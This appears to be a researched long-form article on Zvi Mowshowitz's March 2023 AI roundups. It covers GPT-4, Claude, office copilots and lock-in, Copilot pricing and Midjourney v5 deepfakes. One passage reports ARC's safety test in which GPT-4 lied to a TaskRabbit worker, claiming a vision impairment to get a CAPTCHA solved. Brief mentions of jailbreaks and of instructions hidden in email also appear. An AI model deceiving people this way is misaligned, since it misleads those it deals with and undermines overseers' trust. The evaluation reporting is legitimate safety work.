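# Zvi Mowshowitz's March 2023 coverage of Claude, Microsoft 365 Copilot and Midjourney v5

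## The launches of March 2023 and the weekly roundups that covered them

On 14 March 2023 OpenAI, the company behind the chatbot ChatGPT, released GPT-4, its most capable model up to then. On the same day Anthropic, a company founded by former OpenAI employees, released a model named Claude, and Google announced AI features for Gmail, Docs and its other office programs. Version 5 of Midjourney, which makes pictures from written descriptions, appeared on 15 March. On 16 March Microsoft presented Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that works inside Word, Excel and Outlook. GPT-4 received most of the attention given to these launches.

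In March 2023, Zvi Mowshowitz was about a month into a weekly series on AI news, which he posts on Substack under the name thezvi. He had previously posted regularly about Covid-19, and a game company was making his digital card game. By *AI #42*, at the end of the year, he had published his first article in Vox and was planning a nonprofit.

### How a roundup works

Each roundup is one very long post in numbered sections. In *AI #4*, Mowshowitz remarked that the version of GPT-4 with the largest context window could take in a third of the first Harry Potter book at once, or half of one of his posts. Most items begin with something another person wrote, such as a tweet, an abstract or a passage from a company's announcement, followed by his comment, which can be one line or a page. He works through important documents in order, quoting as he goes. He also tells readers when he hasn't read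 something he links to. In *AI #4*, he links to an Atlantic article and notes that it was behind a paywall and he had skipped it.

The order of Mowshowitz's weekly roundups hardly changes. In *AI #5*, from the end of March, he describes it as a table of contents, 22 sections mostly about new AI capabilities, seven mostly about safety, and then the jokes. *AI #3*, from early March, follows the same order over 26 sections.

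Several headings recur in the roundups. "Language Models Offer Mundane Utility" collects practical uses of AI tools, whose ordinary usefulness Mowshowitz calls "mundane utility." "The Art of the Jailbreak" collects tricks for getting a model to break its rules. Much of the safety material appears under the label NotKillEveryoneism, his word for the concern that AI might kill everyone or do comparable harm. He uses the clumsy name because companies also use "safety" to mean keeping a chatbot from saying offensive things, and he wants to keep the two separate.

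AI #4 also appeared on LessWrong, a forum with a long history of debate about AI risk, but Mowshowitz told readers there that they were not its main intended audience. That may help explain why he writes so much about email drafting despite being so worried about extinction.

### The technology in brief

GPT-4, Claude, Bard and the new office assistants all run on large language models, which are programs that learn from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. They work in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, a model assigns a probability to each possible next token, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. In AI #3, Mowshowitz argued that a good enough predictor has to simulate whatever would have produced the text. When he polled his followers on a strong version of this theory of how the models work internally, only a quarter agreed.

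AI #4 has his account of how a company turns such a program into a product:

1. The company trains the model on as much data as it can get. This is the expensive part.
2. It makes the model answer questions helpfully and avoid, for example, racist remarks. The main tools are fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples, and RLHF.
3. It adds its own touches, such as more fine-tuning or carefully written instructions.

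In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people typically compare pairs of answers, a separate model learns to predict their preferences, and further training pushes the language model toward answers that the separate model scores highly. OpenAI added an automatic grader for GPT-4's refusals. The grader used a written rubric to classify each response as a refusal in the desired style, a refusal in a bad style (such as an evasive one), disallowed content, or a safe answer. Training rewarded GPT-4 for refusing requests that OpenAI already knew were harmful.

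RLHF made GPT-4 much less well calibrated. Before RLHF, when it gave an answer 70% odds, it was right about 70% of the time. Mowshowitz thought the new errors looked human, since people tend to think in a few rough categories like "highly unlikely" and "probably" rather than in exact odds. He guessed that RLHF would strengthen other human biases too, such as the sunk cost fallacy, but he had not tested this, and a LessWrong commenter flatly predicted the opposite.

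His other complaint was that the training made the model less fun. When asked for jokes for a roast, an early GPT-4 wrote the kind a comedian might tell, and the launch version refused. He calls a model "no fun" when it turns down harmless requests along with harmful ones, and he described Claude that way too. Alignment means getting an AI system to do what its makers or users intend, including when it becomes very capable, and he treated all of this as a rather shallow form of it.

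An image generator learns from captioned pictures and makes a new picture to fit a prompt, the user's written description. Stable Diffusion, which people could run on their own computers, starts from random noise and removes it step by step, using the prompt to guide each step. Visual ChatGPT, also released that March, connected ChatGPT to image generators by having it write their prompts.

### What launched, and how far

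People used the word "launch" that month for anything from a working product to a video of one.

| Date (2023) | Product | State at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 14 March | GPT-4 (OpenAI) | Release to paying ChatGPT users; limited access for developers |
| 14 March | Claude (Anthropic) | Release, mainly to businesses, with a sign-up for access |
| 14 March | AI features for Google Workspace, the company's office programs | Announcement, with a small test |
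| 14 March | Developer access to PaLM, Google's language model | Limited test |
| 15 March | Midjourney v5 | Test version, open to paying subscribers |
| 16 March | Microsoft 365 Copilot | Announcement, with a small test |
| 21 March | Bard, Google's chatbot | Limited release through a waiting list |
| 21 March | Firefly, Adobe's image generator | Limited test with a sign-up |
| 22 March | GitHub Copilot X, for programmers | Announcement, with waiting lists for some parts |
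| 23 March | ChatGPT plug-ins | Limited test through a waiting list |
| 28 March | Microsoft Security Copilot | Announcement, with a private test |

Even GPT-4 was only partly available at launch. The programmer Simon Willison (2023) quoted OpenAI's description of a model that accepts images and text, but according to a passage of OpenAI's announcement on the blog mjtsai (2023), image input was starting with a single partner. Slashdot's *OpenAI Announces GPT-4* carried a report that the model would be available to developers and through ChatGPT Plus, the $20-a-month subscription. Subscribers soon ran into a message cap, which had fallen from 100 messages every four hours to 25 every three hours by the time Mowshowitz wrote.

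In AI #4, published on Tuesday 21 March, Mowshowitz reported that neither Google nor Microsoft had given a release date for its office tools. Microsoft had given 20 corporate customers access, including eight from the Fortune 500, but none were talking about it publicly yet.

He was also puzzled that Google had chosen the same day as GPT-4's launch. He suggested that both companies might have wanted to announce on Pi Day (14 March, or 3/14 in the US). His other theory, which he called "galaxy-brained", was that Google wanted insiders to know its features were coming but wanted the general public to miss the news, because advertising something customers can't have yet sends them to a competitor.

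Google opened the waiting list for Bard an hour after AI #4 went up, and Mowshowitz got access three hours later. In AI #5 he judged Bard objectively much less capable than GPT-3.5, the model before GPT-4. Bard answered questions with false premises as if the premises were true, saying, for example, that the Lewinsky scandal hurt Bill Clinton in the 1992 election. But it had information about recent events, used a calculator without prompting and was good at helping Mowshowitz's eight-year-old with homework. Google had started with a small version of its LaMDA model, which needs less computing power, so that it could serve more users and gather more feedback. Mowshowitz found that reasonable, provided not too many people dismissed Bard in the meantime.

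AI #5 covered the remaining products briefly. Mowshowitz told readers they should certainly read about the plug-ins, which let ChatGPT use outside services such as Wolfram Alpha for calculation, and joked about OpenAI's deliberate pace, since GPT-4 had been out for over a full week. Copilot X was to add a chat window to the programmer's editor and describe code changes automatically. Security Copilot worried him a little because attackers might hijack a security tool that runs on a language model. He wrote that Firefly all seemed pretty standard, then asked whether anyone remembered when it would have been impressive.

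Mowshowitz had touched on some of these subjects earlier, in AI #3. He opened its section on images with a collection of Midjourney threads. He also described an email routine that anticipated the office assistants. The sender types bullet points, a language model turns them into a polite email, and the recipient's model turns the email back into bullet points. He thought this was excellent because everyone gets to be polite and nobody has to read the padding.

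### How AI #4 divided its space

AI #4 opens with "Somehow, this was last week:" above a picture listing the biggest events. Below the picture, the text only jokingly excludes the banking crisis then under way and adds Visual ChatGPT as an afterthought before the post turns to GPT-4.

Sections 4 to 8, several thousand words, cover OpenAI's announcement and the accompanying safety paper, which OpenAI called a system card. More than 50 outside experts had helped OpenAI look for dangers, from weapons advice to help with cyberattacks. Mowshowitz was most interested in a test by the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, of whether GPT-4 could copy itself, gather resources and avoid being shut down. ARC gave the model a way to run code, reason in writing and delegate to copies of itself. In one task, GPT-4 messaged a worker on the odd-job site TaskRabbit to get a CAPTCHA solved, a puzzle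 websites use to keep bots out. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 reasoned that it should not reveal that it was and should make up an excuse, then replied that it had a vision impairment.

OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 was "probably" not yet capable of replicating on its own. Mowshowitz thought "probably" was nowhere near good enough for releasing a model. He also pointed out that ARC had never tested the final version, which was better at solving problems, and had been unable to fine-tune the model, which some outsiders were bound to try. Still, he was very pleased that the test had happened at all. He saw it as practice for a time when such tests would matter, and called the whole safety effort a first serious rehearsal.

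Sections 12 to 15 return to GPT-4, with lists of what it could and could not do, a scheme for one-click lawsuits against robocallers, and jailbreaks. In total, nine of the 33 sections cover GPT-4.

Section 19 is devoted to image generation and is between 500 and 600 words long. The name Midjourney v5 does not appear in its text. Mowshowitz uses the longest paragraph to ask for a simple guide to making high-quality images, ideally with software on his own machine, and most of the rest to discuss whether people will still value human artists.

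Mowshowitz covered Claude's release in three sentences, about seventy words, at the end of section 9. He wrote that Claude seemed not to be producing an endless string of alignment failures, though people might not be trying hard yet, and somebody had already got it to give instructions for hotwiring a car. He added that at least one report attributed the improvement largely to Claude also being no fun. The last sentence links to the sign-up page. Claude comes up again in section 25, as part of a discussion of Anthropic's plans.

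The office tools got more coverage. Section 9 describes what Google and Microsoft had shown, section 10 discusses which AI companies can keep competitors from copying their products and taking the profits, and section 11 gives Mowshowitz's answer in barely a hundred words. In his summary he called the office announcements a big deal that he didn't think was "getting the attention it deserves", even if it was predictable, and urged readers to look at section 9 at least.

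He gives no figures for that, and mainstream news was barely covering AI of any kind. NPR's comedy quiz *Wait Wait... Don't Tell Me!* made one tiny joke about GPT that week and did not treat GPT-4 as news. His complaint therefore makes most sense if it is about people who already followed AI and were busy with GPT-4. His own roundup also favors GPT-4, with nine sections to Copilot's three. But in those three he develops a business argument, which he does not do for Claude or Midjourney. He argues that an assistant that already has a customer's email and documents could lead that customer to use everything else the company sells.

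## Microsoft 365 Copilot, Google's office tools and the argument about lock-in

In March 2023, Google showed AI features for fairly ordinary office chores. They would summarize a user's email and draft replies, take notes in meetings, proofread documents and make presentations with pictures. In AI #4, Mowshowitz called this awesome and said he would bet strongly on Google's ability to build it. Microsoft's half-hour video impressed him just as much. He also quoted the technology writer Ben Parr, who thought the best thing about Google's tools was that they worked across programs, so a user could turn an email into a document, or a document into slides, without copying and pasting. Mowshowitz thought this would change which company people bought all their software from.

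### The argument

To use a separate chatbot for help with an email, the user has to leave the email program, paste in the message and explain the background. Mowshowitz expected this to be a substantial barrier in practice, because the chatbot lacks the context of the user's emails, documents and preferences. An assistant inside Gmail already has the email thread, and perhaps the document that the thread is about.

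An office AI assistant can use only what the customer keeps with the company that makes it, which gives the customer a reason to move other work there too, even work that another company's program handles well. Mowshowitz expected that if he chose Google, he would do more of his work in Google's products to supply the context, and that if he chose Microsoft, he would want to switch over his email, spreadsheets, documents, presentations and meetings. He therefore thought the companies were competing for much more than the chance to sell a tenth of their customers a $10 add-on. He described the contest as "a package deal, super high stakes, winner take all," in which whoever had the better set of products would lock in the best customers for everything.

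A consultant who uses Gmail but writes in Word gets an email from a client asking about the delivery dates in last month's proposal. Google's assistant can read the email but not the proposal, which is a Word file on her laptop, and Microsoft's can read only the proposal. If she writes her next proposal in Google Docs, Google's assistant can draft the whole reply to a question like this, and it then makes sense to keep her calendar and spreadsheets with Google as well. Moving her email to Outlook would have the same effect in Microsoft's favor.

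The example also shows a gap in the argument. The consultant has a good reason to settle on one company, but that reason doesn't determine which one. If the two assistants are about equally good, she will probably choose the company that already has most of her work, and somebody else will choose the other. One company would win the whole market only if its assistant were so much better that the other company's customers would put up with the trouble of moving.

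Mowshowitz acted on his own argument. He told the head of the company making his digital card game that they needed to get ready to migrate more of their work, so that they could use the new tools when they arrived. Neither product was out yet, which he called "one little problem".

### Why the model was a weak moat

In business, a moat is a lasting advantage that stops competitors from copying a product and taking its profits. Mowshowitz had doubts about the obvious candidate for an AI company's moat, the model itself, because of Stanford University's Alpaca model.

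According to Mowshowitz, only the initial training of these models is very expensive. The Stanford researchers skipped it by starting from LLaMA, Meta's existing language model. They then trained LLaMA on 52,000 prompts with GPT-3.5's answers. Mowshowitz reports that this cost about $100 and that the resulting model performed about as well as GPT-3.5 on one evaluation.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned that AI could kill everyone, argued that a company selling broad access to its model also gives competitors what they need to make a near-copy. He thought few people realized how important this was. He saw three ways for an AI company to stay profitable. It could have an advantage that doesn't depend on the model's abilities, keep the model's inputs and outputs away from customers, or successfully sue the copiers. Nobody had tried suing yet, and he expected that even a win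 would only push the copies onto file-sharing networks.

Mowshowitz raised this on a podcast with Nathan Labenz, who hosts a show about AI. Labenz doubted that such copying would work outside specialized areas without vastly more training data. Mowshowitz replied that more data is easy enough to get, and that customers often care only about a specialized area. A week later, in AI #5, he concluded that even Alpaca's training had been more than was needed. Dolly, a model far smaller than GPT-3, had learned to follow instructions in three hours, at trivial cost.

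This is decent evidence that helpfulness is cheap to copy, but much weaker evidence that general ability is, because one evaluation can't show that Alpaca matched GPT-3.5 at everything. Alpaca was also built on Meta's LLaMA, which was the expensive part, and Meta was sending copyright notices to get LLaMA taken off the web. A company with a better starting model would still have something that competitors couldn't copy for $100.

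Mowshowitz relied on that point two months later. A leaked memo by a Google employee had claimed that neither Google nor OpenAI had a moat, because free models were catching up. In *AI #11*, he rejected this and wrote that "the value of a marginally superior model is immense." He said he would only start to think about canceling his $20 ChatGPT subscription when a free model reached about the level of "GPT-3.95" and had all the same features.

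His answer in March had been context. Google had "tons and tons" of his and Microsoft had less, but he pointed out that he could connect his Gmail to Outlook and download his documents and blog to a Windows computer, after which Microsoft might have even more. If customers can move their context this way, it works as a moat only as long as moving it is inconvenient.

AI #5 applies the same reasoning to programmers. GitHub, which Microsoft owns, had just announced Copilot X. Mowshowitz quoted and agreed with a commentator who thought established companies were adding AI to their products faster than startups could build new ones. He thought a startup might have a head start or a better model, but for most practical purposes he would rather have the assistant that was ready to go and knew his context, "even if it's not strictly as powerful."

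That seems to conflict with the "immense" value of a slightly better model. Both can be true, because AI #11 compares chatbots that have the same features, while AI #5 compares an integrated assistant with a separate one. But he doesn't say in either post how much better the separate assistant would have to be before he'd choose it, and the lock-in argument depends heavily on that.

### Handing over the accounts

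ChatGPT's new plug-ins included one that could connect to all of a user's accounts, including email. This gave an outside assistant access to the user's context, which AI #4 had treated a week earlier as the big advantage of Google and Microsoft. Mowshowitz's reservations about such tools were mostly about security.

In AI #5, Mowshowitz discussed a startup's product that would write a new app for every request and run it with all of the user's permissions. He preferred Google's and Microsoft's assistants, which would do specific things that the user asked for and could check, with permissions the user had already vetted. He would have liked to try the startup's version, but he stayed off the waiting list because even a fairly low yearly chance of a data breach or identity theft would outweigh the benefits. Since the number of companies that could lose all his passwords to a hacker couldn't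 be zero, he wrote, "the next best number is one."

This is a second argument for lock-in, and it favors whichever company already has the email. But that company still faces security risks. In May 2023, Microsoft announced Windows Copilot, an assistant with access to all of a user's programs and windows. Mowshowitz wrote in *AI #13* that the big question was how to balance usefulness and security. He called this level of access "highly dangerous for many obvious reasons" but didn't list them. One is that an assistant that reads incoming email also reads any instructions a stranger has hidden there.

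### What the assistants cost

Mowshowitz made his price prediction in response to Bill Gates, who had written that market forces wouldn't naturally produce AI products that help the poorest. Mowshowitz thought this was obviously wrong. He expected competition to push the price of the most useful AI toward zero, and noted that GitHub's assistant for programmers cost just $10 a month. Neither Microsoft 365 Copilot nor Google's equivalent had a price yet, but he wrote that he would be "very surprised if these are premium products."

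Microsoft announced that July that Copilot would cost $30 per user per month, on top of subscriptions that already cost between $12.50 and $57, according to Fortune (2023). Office Watch's *Why pay $30 extra a month just for Copilot?* noted that this would more than triple the cost of the cheapest eligible plan, from $12.50 to $42.50. Mowshowitz got this wrong, as did most commentators, who had guessed $10 or $15 at most.

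Microsoft's *Flexible Copilot plans for every organization* still lists an official price of $30 for large organizations, though a more basic Copilot Chat now comes with the ordinary subscription. Foley (2026), in *Microsoft: Expect Capacity Constraints, CapEx Acceleration to Continue*, reports that discounts of 20 to 40% are common, which would bring the price down to between $18 and $24. Microsoft also sells a $99 bundle, E7, that combines Copilot with its other business software and tools for managing AI agents.

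In November 2026 Microsoft began to limit how much people without a paid license can use Copilot Chat. It doesn't publish the limits, and a company's administrators can't see them, as Millward (2026) reported in *Microsoft Starts Limiting Copilot Chat Usage For Users Without Paid Licenses*.

The prediction eventually proved more accurate for Google. Google also first sold its assistant as an extra, but later included it in its ordinary business plans and set new prices for them. Google now lists a Starter plan at $7 per user per month, which includes its Gemini assistant in Gmail, and a Standard plan at $14. So a company can get Google's email, documents and assistant for about half of Microsoft's list price for Copilot alone. Google's customers can't refuse the assistant and keep the old price, so it isn't quite free.

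AI #5 also states that Bard "is going to cost $10/month", half the price of a ChatGPT subscription. This seems to have been a mistake, because Bard was free. Google later started charging individuals for its better models, at about the price of ChatGPT Plus. *Google is now emailing Gemini subscribers about a change* (Sharma, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the cheapest plan that would keep access to Google's Pro models cost $19.99 a month.

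### Who bought Copilot

Copilot sold slowly for a product that was supposed to reorganize the whole market. *Microsoft pushed Copilot everywhere, but barely anyone bought it* (Vivek, 2026) reports that more than three years after the announcement, fewer than 4.5% of Microsoft 365's commercial customers were paying for Copilot, and far fewer used it every week.

Three weeks after that report, the number was out of date. On Microsoft's July 2026 earnings call, chief executive Satya Nadella announced more than 30 million paid Copilot seats, up from 20 million a quarter earlier. Foley puts the new figure at roughly 7% of more than 450 million. Twenty million would be about 4.4%, so the two reports are consistent. The new customers include some very large organizations, such as NHS England, which is giving Copilot to 505,000 staff.

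It's harder to tell how much people use it. Nadella said average weekly engagement was on par with Outlook and Teams, but he didn't define engagement, and his claim is difficult to reconcile with Vivek's report. Millward (2026), in *Microsoft Q1 Earnings*, reports that by the following quarter the number of daily users had grown more than fivefold in a year, but Microsoft gave no new total.

In AI #11, Mowshowitz had noticed one possible reason for a slow start. Google was promising to generate spreadsheet templates and speaker notes automatically, and he remarked that it is hard for such features to be useful on balance. Even an assistant with all the relevant context can produce a first draft that takes longer to fix than writing one from scratch would.

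There is also little sign that customers changed suites. Microsoft's paid commercial seats grew 6% in the year to July 2026, mostly among smaller businesses and frontline workers such as shop staff. That figure doesn't separate customers who left Google from companies that hired more people, but even if every new seat had come from Google, Microsoft would be taking over the market slowly. Revenue from the online version of the commercial suite grew 14% over the same period, and Microsoft partly credited Copilot for the higher revenue per user. So far, Copilot seems to be helping Microsoft earn more from existing customers more than it is winning customers from Google.

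This is roughly what one would expect if the two assistants are similar. The context that makes an assistant useful also makes it harder for customers to leave its owner's office suite, so lock-in can sustain two large companies as easily as it can give one company the whole market. Mowshowitz's description of the pull on a single customer holds up much better than "winner take all" does.

His doubts that the model is a moat have also held up well, at least in office software. Microsoft now offers models from OpenAI, Anthropic and others alongside its own. Nadella told investors that the company keeps context and memory separate from any one family of models, so that "every model is substitutable." In Excel, one of Microsoft's own cheaper models does about as well as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 on the most common tasks. By October 2026, 90% of Copilot queries went through a mode that picks the model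 for the user.

The model makers can still benefit from this. Microsoft still offers programmers OpenAI's and Anthropic's models for harder work, and it recorded a $3.2 billion gain on its investment in Anthropic in the same quarter. GitHub is also mixed evidence for Mowshowitz's view of integration. GitHub Copilot has 50 million users, but every major competing coding agent also runs on GitHub.

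### Outside assistants in Gmail

Holding a user's data protects Microsoft and Google from competitors only if those competitors can't access it, and by 2026 many could. Joshua McKenty, who runs the security company Polyguard, uses a startup's agent (a program that carries out tasks on a user's behalf) to sort his Gmail for urgent messages, and Anthropic's Claude to draft his replies. This gives him AI help with his email without using Google's assistant.

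On 24 November 2026, Google changed the terms for tools like these when its *Simplifying agent access while keeping organizations in control* (2026) announced the general release of servers that let outside agents work with Gmail, Drive, Docs and other programs through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI to other software. According to Parekh's *AI: Google Puts a Toll Gate on AI Agents* (2026), agents that bypass these servers and use Google's older connections will be held to free-tier limits from February 2027. From April, heavy users of the servers will pay $0.10 to $0.50 per 1,000 requests.

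The fee is small. An app that makes 100,000 requests a day would pay between $10 and $50 before discounts, and Google says that more than 99% of the developers using agents with its office programs will stay within the free tier. More importantly, Google gains more control over what an outside agent can see and do. Its servers return summaries instead of the raw data that older connections returned, which Google presents as a way to save money and time. They also require the user's confirmation before an agent sends an email or changes who can see a file. Mowshowitz would presumably have welcomed the confirmation requirement in 2023.

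Customers and developers complained anyway, The Information reported in *Google Tightens Its Grip on Gmail Data*. Guido Appenzeller, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, said his firm might have to leave Gmail because it builds its own agents on top of Google's programs. The firm would then be changing office suites over AI, but to keep using outside agents rather than to get a better built-in one.

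Google says its own agents are subject to the same rules. McKenty fears Google's agents will end up with privileges that no others get. If he's right, an assistant from another company would again lack much of the user's context, as Mowshowitz assumed in AI #4.

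## Midjourney v5, image generators and fake photographs

Mowshowitz doesn't name Midjourney v5 in the text of AI #4 or AI #5, but he does write about image generators, and some of the fake photographs he discusses came from version 5.

### What version 5 changed

The Decoder's *Midjourney v5 is now available* reported that version 5 offered more detail, fewer errors in portraits of famous people and twice the resolution of version 4. In its comparison using the prompt "a tree made of money", version 4 drew an illustration and version 5 made what looked like a photograph of a museum installation. David Holz, Midjourney's founder, called the new version a "professional mode". It was less tied to particular artistic styles, but users might have to write longer prompts specifying things like lighting and mood.

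Willison later described version 5 as the first to produce photorealistic images reliably. It was also much better at drawing hands. Earlier generators often got the fingers wrong, which made AI pictures easy to spot. Hyperallergic's *AI Image Generators Finally Figured Out Hands* reported that version 5 could draw hands with five fingers, though not always. Schonauer's *State of the Art, 1* (2023), written for a photography newsletter, covered both GPT-4 and version 5 under a headline suggesting that version 5 might be scarier.

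Mowshowitz wrote in AI #4 that the hands problem "has mostly been fixed." He also reported that, for the first time, he had mistaken a real photograph, of a woman on Twitter, for a Midjourney image. On CivitAi, a site where people share image models and the pictures they make with them, he saw many images he couldn't have told from photographs, some of them of identifiable people.

He had more trouble making such pictures himself. None of the guides people sent him let him copy a prompt from CivitAi and get a picture as good as the original. By AI #5 he had noticed much better results when he asked for a specific person the model knew well. Generic people came out "weird and alien", while the famous ones mostly just had crazy eyes. If that was generally true, the people who were easiest to fake were also those whose fake pictures would spread most widely.

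### Will people still pay artists?

The economist Robin Hanson expected AI to test a claim from his book *The Elephant in the Brain*, that people like art mainly because they admire the artists. If he is right, people will soon care less about the kinds of art and writing that AI does well, just as they lost interest in realistic paintings when photographs appeared.

Mowshowitz quoted this in AI #4 and replied that he found a lot of AI art gorgeous, tended to admire the painting rather than the artist, and looked forward to having any image he could imagine on demand. This is a weak objection, because Hanson was talking about people in general and Mowshowitz described only his own taste. Both could be right, since demand for pictures can grow while admiration for making them by hand declines. In Hanson's own example, people still wanted realistic portraits of their families after photography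 arrived, and they got them from a camera.

Mowshowitz's attitude is arguably the more worrying one for artists' incomes, because a customer who only wants the picture has no reason to keep paying a human, unlike one who admires the artist. AI #5 quotes a customer who only wants the picture, the economist Bryan Caplan. Having just seen GPT-4 get an A on his exam, Caplan thought it had become more likely that the next version of DALL-E, OpenAI's image generator, could illustrate his third graphic novel, which he said would be "a great blessing."

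Mowshowitz still wasn't worried about demand for artists in the near term. Somebody would have to decide what to generate and work out how to get the best results, and he thought existing artists would have a big head start at both. He also expected more ambitious kinds of art, for example in virtual reality. One commenter disagreed, arguing that artists can charge what they do mainly because producing art by hand takes years of training, rather than because they have good taste. Once a program does the drawing, the commenter argued, most of that value is gone, and people without the training can take most of the new jobs.

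I think the commenter has the better of this argument where customers need a fixed number of pictures.

In the same post, Mowshowitz made a similar point about jobs in general, warning against professions with only a fixed amount of work to do. His own digital card game needs one picture per card, however cheap pictures become. A studio that responds to lower prices by making far more elaborate games might employ as many artists as before.

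Early evidence supported the commenter. In a January 2024 survey by the Society of Authors, a British trade union whose members include illustrators, 26% of the illustrators who answered said they had already lost work to generative AI. People who have lost work may be more likely to respond, and the survey doesn't show how many artists found new work using the same tools.

### Style, copying and consent

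AI #4 also quotes a memo that Microsoft employees who worked on AI ethics wrote around the time the company laid off one of its ethics teams. They had tested Microsoft's Bing Image Creator with prompts that gave only an artist's name and a medium, such as painting or sculpture. The results were almost impossible to tell from the artist's own work. The employees suggested blocking the names of living artists.

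Mowshowitz thought the test result was good news. He agreed that a generator shouldn't exactly copy an existing work, but he expected slight prompt engineering to fix that. The employees had also written that few artists had probably consented to their work being used as training data. Mowshowitz joked that demanding consent for all training data was the kind of thing that gets an entire ethics board fired.

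His legal position is stronger on style than on the rest, since US copyright protects particular works and not an artist's general manner. But changing the prompt doesn't help an artist who objects to the training itself, and it doesn't get anyone paid. Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes elsewhere in the post, pointed out that artists were getting no royalties from Midjourney's income, because that would require somebody to pay them now instead of promising to share the wealth later.

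The joke about consent was soon out of date. Adobe launched Firefly the day AI #4 came out, and advertised that it had trained the model on its own stock library, openly licensed work and work whose copyright had expired. Adobe, one of the largest companies in the business, evidently thought permission was a selling point. Mowshowitz didn't mention the training data when he called Firefly pretty standard in AI #5.

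The same post covers Canva, a design program with 125 million users. Its new tools could erase or replace part of a picture, build a design template around an image, or make a slide deck. Mowshowitz did not comment on these tools specifically. They fit his argument about office assistants fairly well, because someone already designing a poster in Canva has little reason to open a separate image generator, even a better one.

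Copying has been a bigger problem for Midjourney than Mowshowitz expected. Three artists had already sued it and two other companies in January 2023 over the use of their work in training. In June 2025 Disney and Universal sued Midjourney over pictures of their characters, including Darth Vader and the Minions, and Warner Bros. Discovery followed in September. Midjourney argues that its training is fair use. The studios argue that Midjourney could block their characters, as it already blocks violence and nudity. If the studios are right, the fix is as easy as Mowshowitz said, but he assumed the company would want to make it.

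### The fakes of March 2023

On 20 March 2023, when prosecutors in New York appeared close to charging Donald Trump, Eliot Higgins made fake pictures of Trump being arrested. Higgins founded Bellingcat, a group that investigates events using public sources such as online photographs. The Decoder's *Fake Trump images herald the deepfake era* reports that he used Midjourney v5. BuzzFeed News counted 50 images. In the early ones, police officers drag Trump to the ground. Lead Stories' *Images of Trump Arrest Are Not Real Photos but AI-Generated Images* (2023) describes later ones in which Trump works out in a prison gym and escapes through a tunnel to a McDonald's.

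Reports differ on how open Higgins was about using AI. PBS's *Fake AI images of Putin, Trump being arrested spread online* reports that he clearly stated in the thread that AI had made the pictures. Vice's *People Are Creating Records of Fake Historical Events Using AI* reports that he didn't explicitly label them and that many people believed them. Both could be true, because people could copy the pictures from the thread without his explanation.

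Higgins said Midjourney then locked him out. The company also banned the word "arrested" from prompts. This is a crude fix, because it blocks harmless pictures too and users can describe an arrest in other words. Good Morning America reported that Holz told ABC News the company was working on more "nuanced moderation policies".

Mowshowitz's first example in AI #5 is a convincing fake of Trump "doing something he would never do." He doesn't describe it further in the text. It may be a picture of Trump praying on one knee, which Trump shared that week. *Donald Trump Shares Deepfake Photograph of Himself on Social Media* (2023) credits that picture to Higgins and version 5 as well, though this is less certain than for the arrest pictures. Another example shows congresswoman Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, and is probably the fake of her holding hands with Elon Musk that Snopes debunked. It isn't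 clear which generator produced it.

The creator of the third example, "The 2001 Great Cascadia 9.1 Earthquake & Tsunami", posted it on Reddit's Midjourney forum when version 5 was the current model, so it almost certainly came from that version. Vice reported that people on the forum were inventing historical disasters and illustrating them with slideshows in the style of news photographs, including scenes of press conferences and cleanup. The text of AI #5 doesn't mention the month's most famous version 5 fake, Pope Francis in a white puffer jacket.

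### Why Mowshowitz wasn't alarmed

Mowshowitz found several clear flaws in the Cascadia pictures and called them obviously fake. He thought even the better ones proved no more than a picture of someone in front of rubble, which could be from anywhere. A person could have written the accompanying story in five minutes. He conceded that some fakes might have fooled him two years earlier, that others were good enough to worry him more, and that they would keep improving. He still didn't think they changed the nature of the problem much.

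Mowshowitz wrote that he had used Stable Diffusion enough to see the little things wrong right away. His confidence deserves some suspicion, because people who spot some fakes don't know how many others they missed. Research summarized on the blog Balloon Juice found that people rated AI-generated white faces as more realistic than photographs of real white people, and that those more confident in their answers were more likely to be wrong.

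His conclusion doesn't depend on whether people can spot the fakes by looking, though. A magnitude 9.1 earthquake on the west coast of North America would have left thousands of witnesses and years of news coverage, so anyone who doubts the pictures can check. Freethought Blogs' *How dangerous are deepfakes?* (2023) relays a similar argument by the writer Daniel Immerwahr that people look for corroboration rather than simply accept what they see. Immerwahr also drew on the philosopher Joshua Habgood-Coote, who thinks panic about deepfakes depends on imagining that other people are dangerously gullible. Photographers were altering their pictures long before computers, and in 1904 one critic noted that nearly every professional did it.

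Checking works best for large public events. A fake of someone in private may have no witnesses to contradict it, and even a public fake can do damage in the hours before a correction arrives. Mowshowitz had discussed one such danger in AI #4, which came out during the banking crisis, when he wrote that someone might use a fake to start a bank run. He noted that unconvincing fakes had often worked before. People who don't believe a fake can still pretend to, or worry that others will believe it. A depositor who expects other depositors to panic has a good reason to withdraw money too. On this account, making a fake more realistic adds little, because crude fakes can already have this effect.

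Mowshowitz was correspondingly skeptical of holding toolmakers responsible for deception. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, had warned that its rules against deception could cover a tool "effectively designed to deceive", even if its maker intended something else. It told companies to consider whether they should sell such a product. In AI #5, Mowshowitz agreed that companies shouldn't fool people with fakes, and that nobody should sell a button for faking a kidnapping. But he thought expecting the makers of general tools to prevent fraud was a lot like expecting a word processor to detect lies.

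### What happened to the fakes

In July 2025, a real magnitude 8.8 earthquake struck off the far east coast of Russia. Elmas (2025) reported in *Tsunami images test truth after Russian earthquake* that dozens of false tsunami videos spread on social media. Some were made with AI tools, and others were old footage of earlier disasters with new captions. The old footage needed no AI, which supports Mowshowitz's view that the problem hadn't changed in kind. However, a single compilation of AI-generated tsunami clips had more than 11 million views by early August, according to Elmas (2025) in *PNG social media account sharing fake tsunami footage made with AI*. The view count doesn't show how many people believed the clips, but even a small share of 11 million could matter during a tsunami warning.

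Political fakes are often not meant to fool anyone. The Bulwark's *The Slop Doctrine* argues that kitschy right-wing propaganda existed in the US before image generators, which only made it cheaper, easier and faster to produce. In April 2026, an Iran-based group was releasing AI-generated videos of Trump and Benjamin Netanyahu as Lego figures, set to rap. The blogger msuiche noted in *From La Fontaine to LEGO* that security experts had spent years preparing for realistic fakes of world leaders, but cartoons appeared instead.

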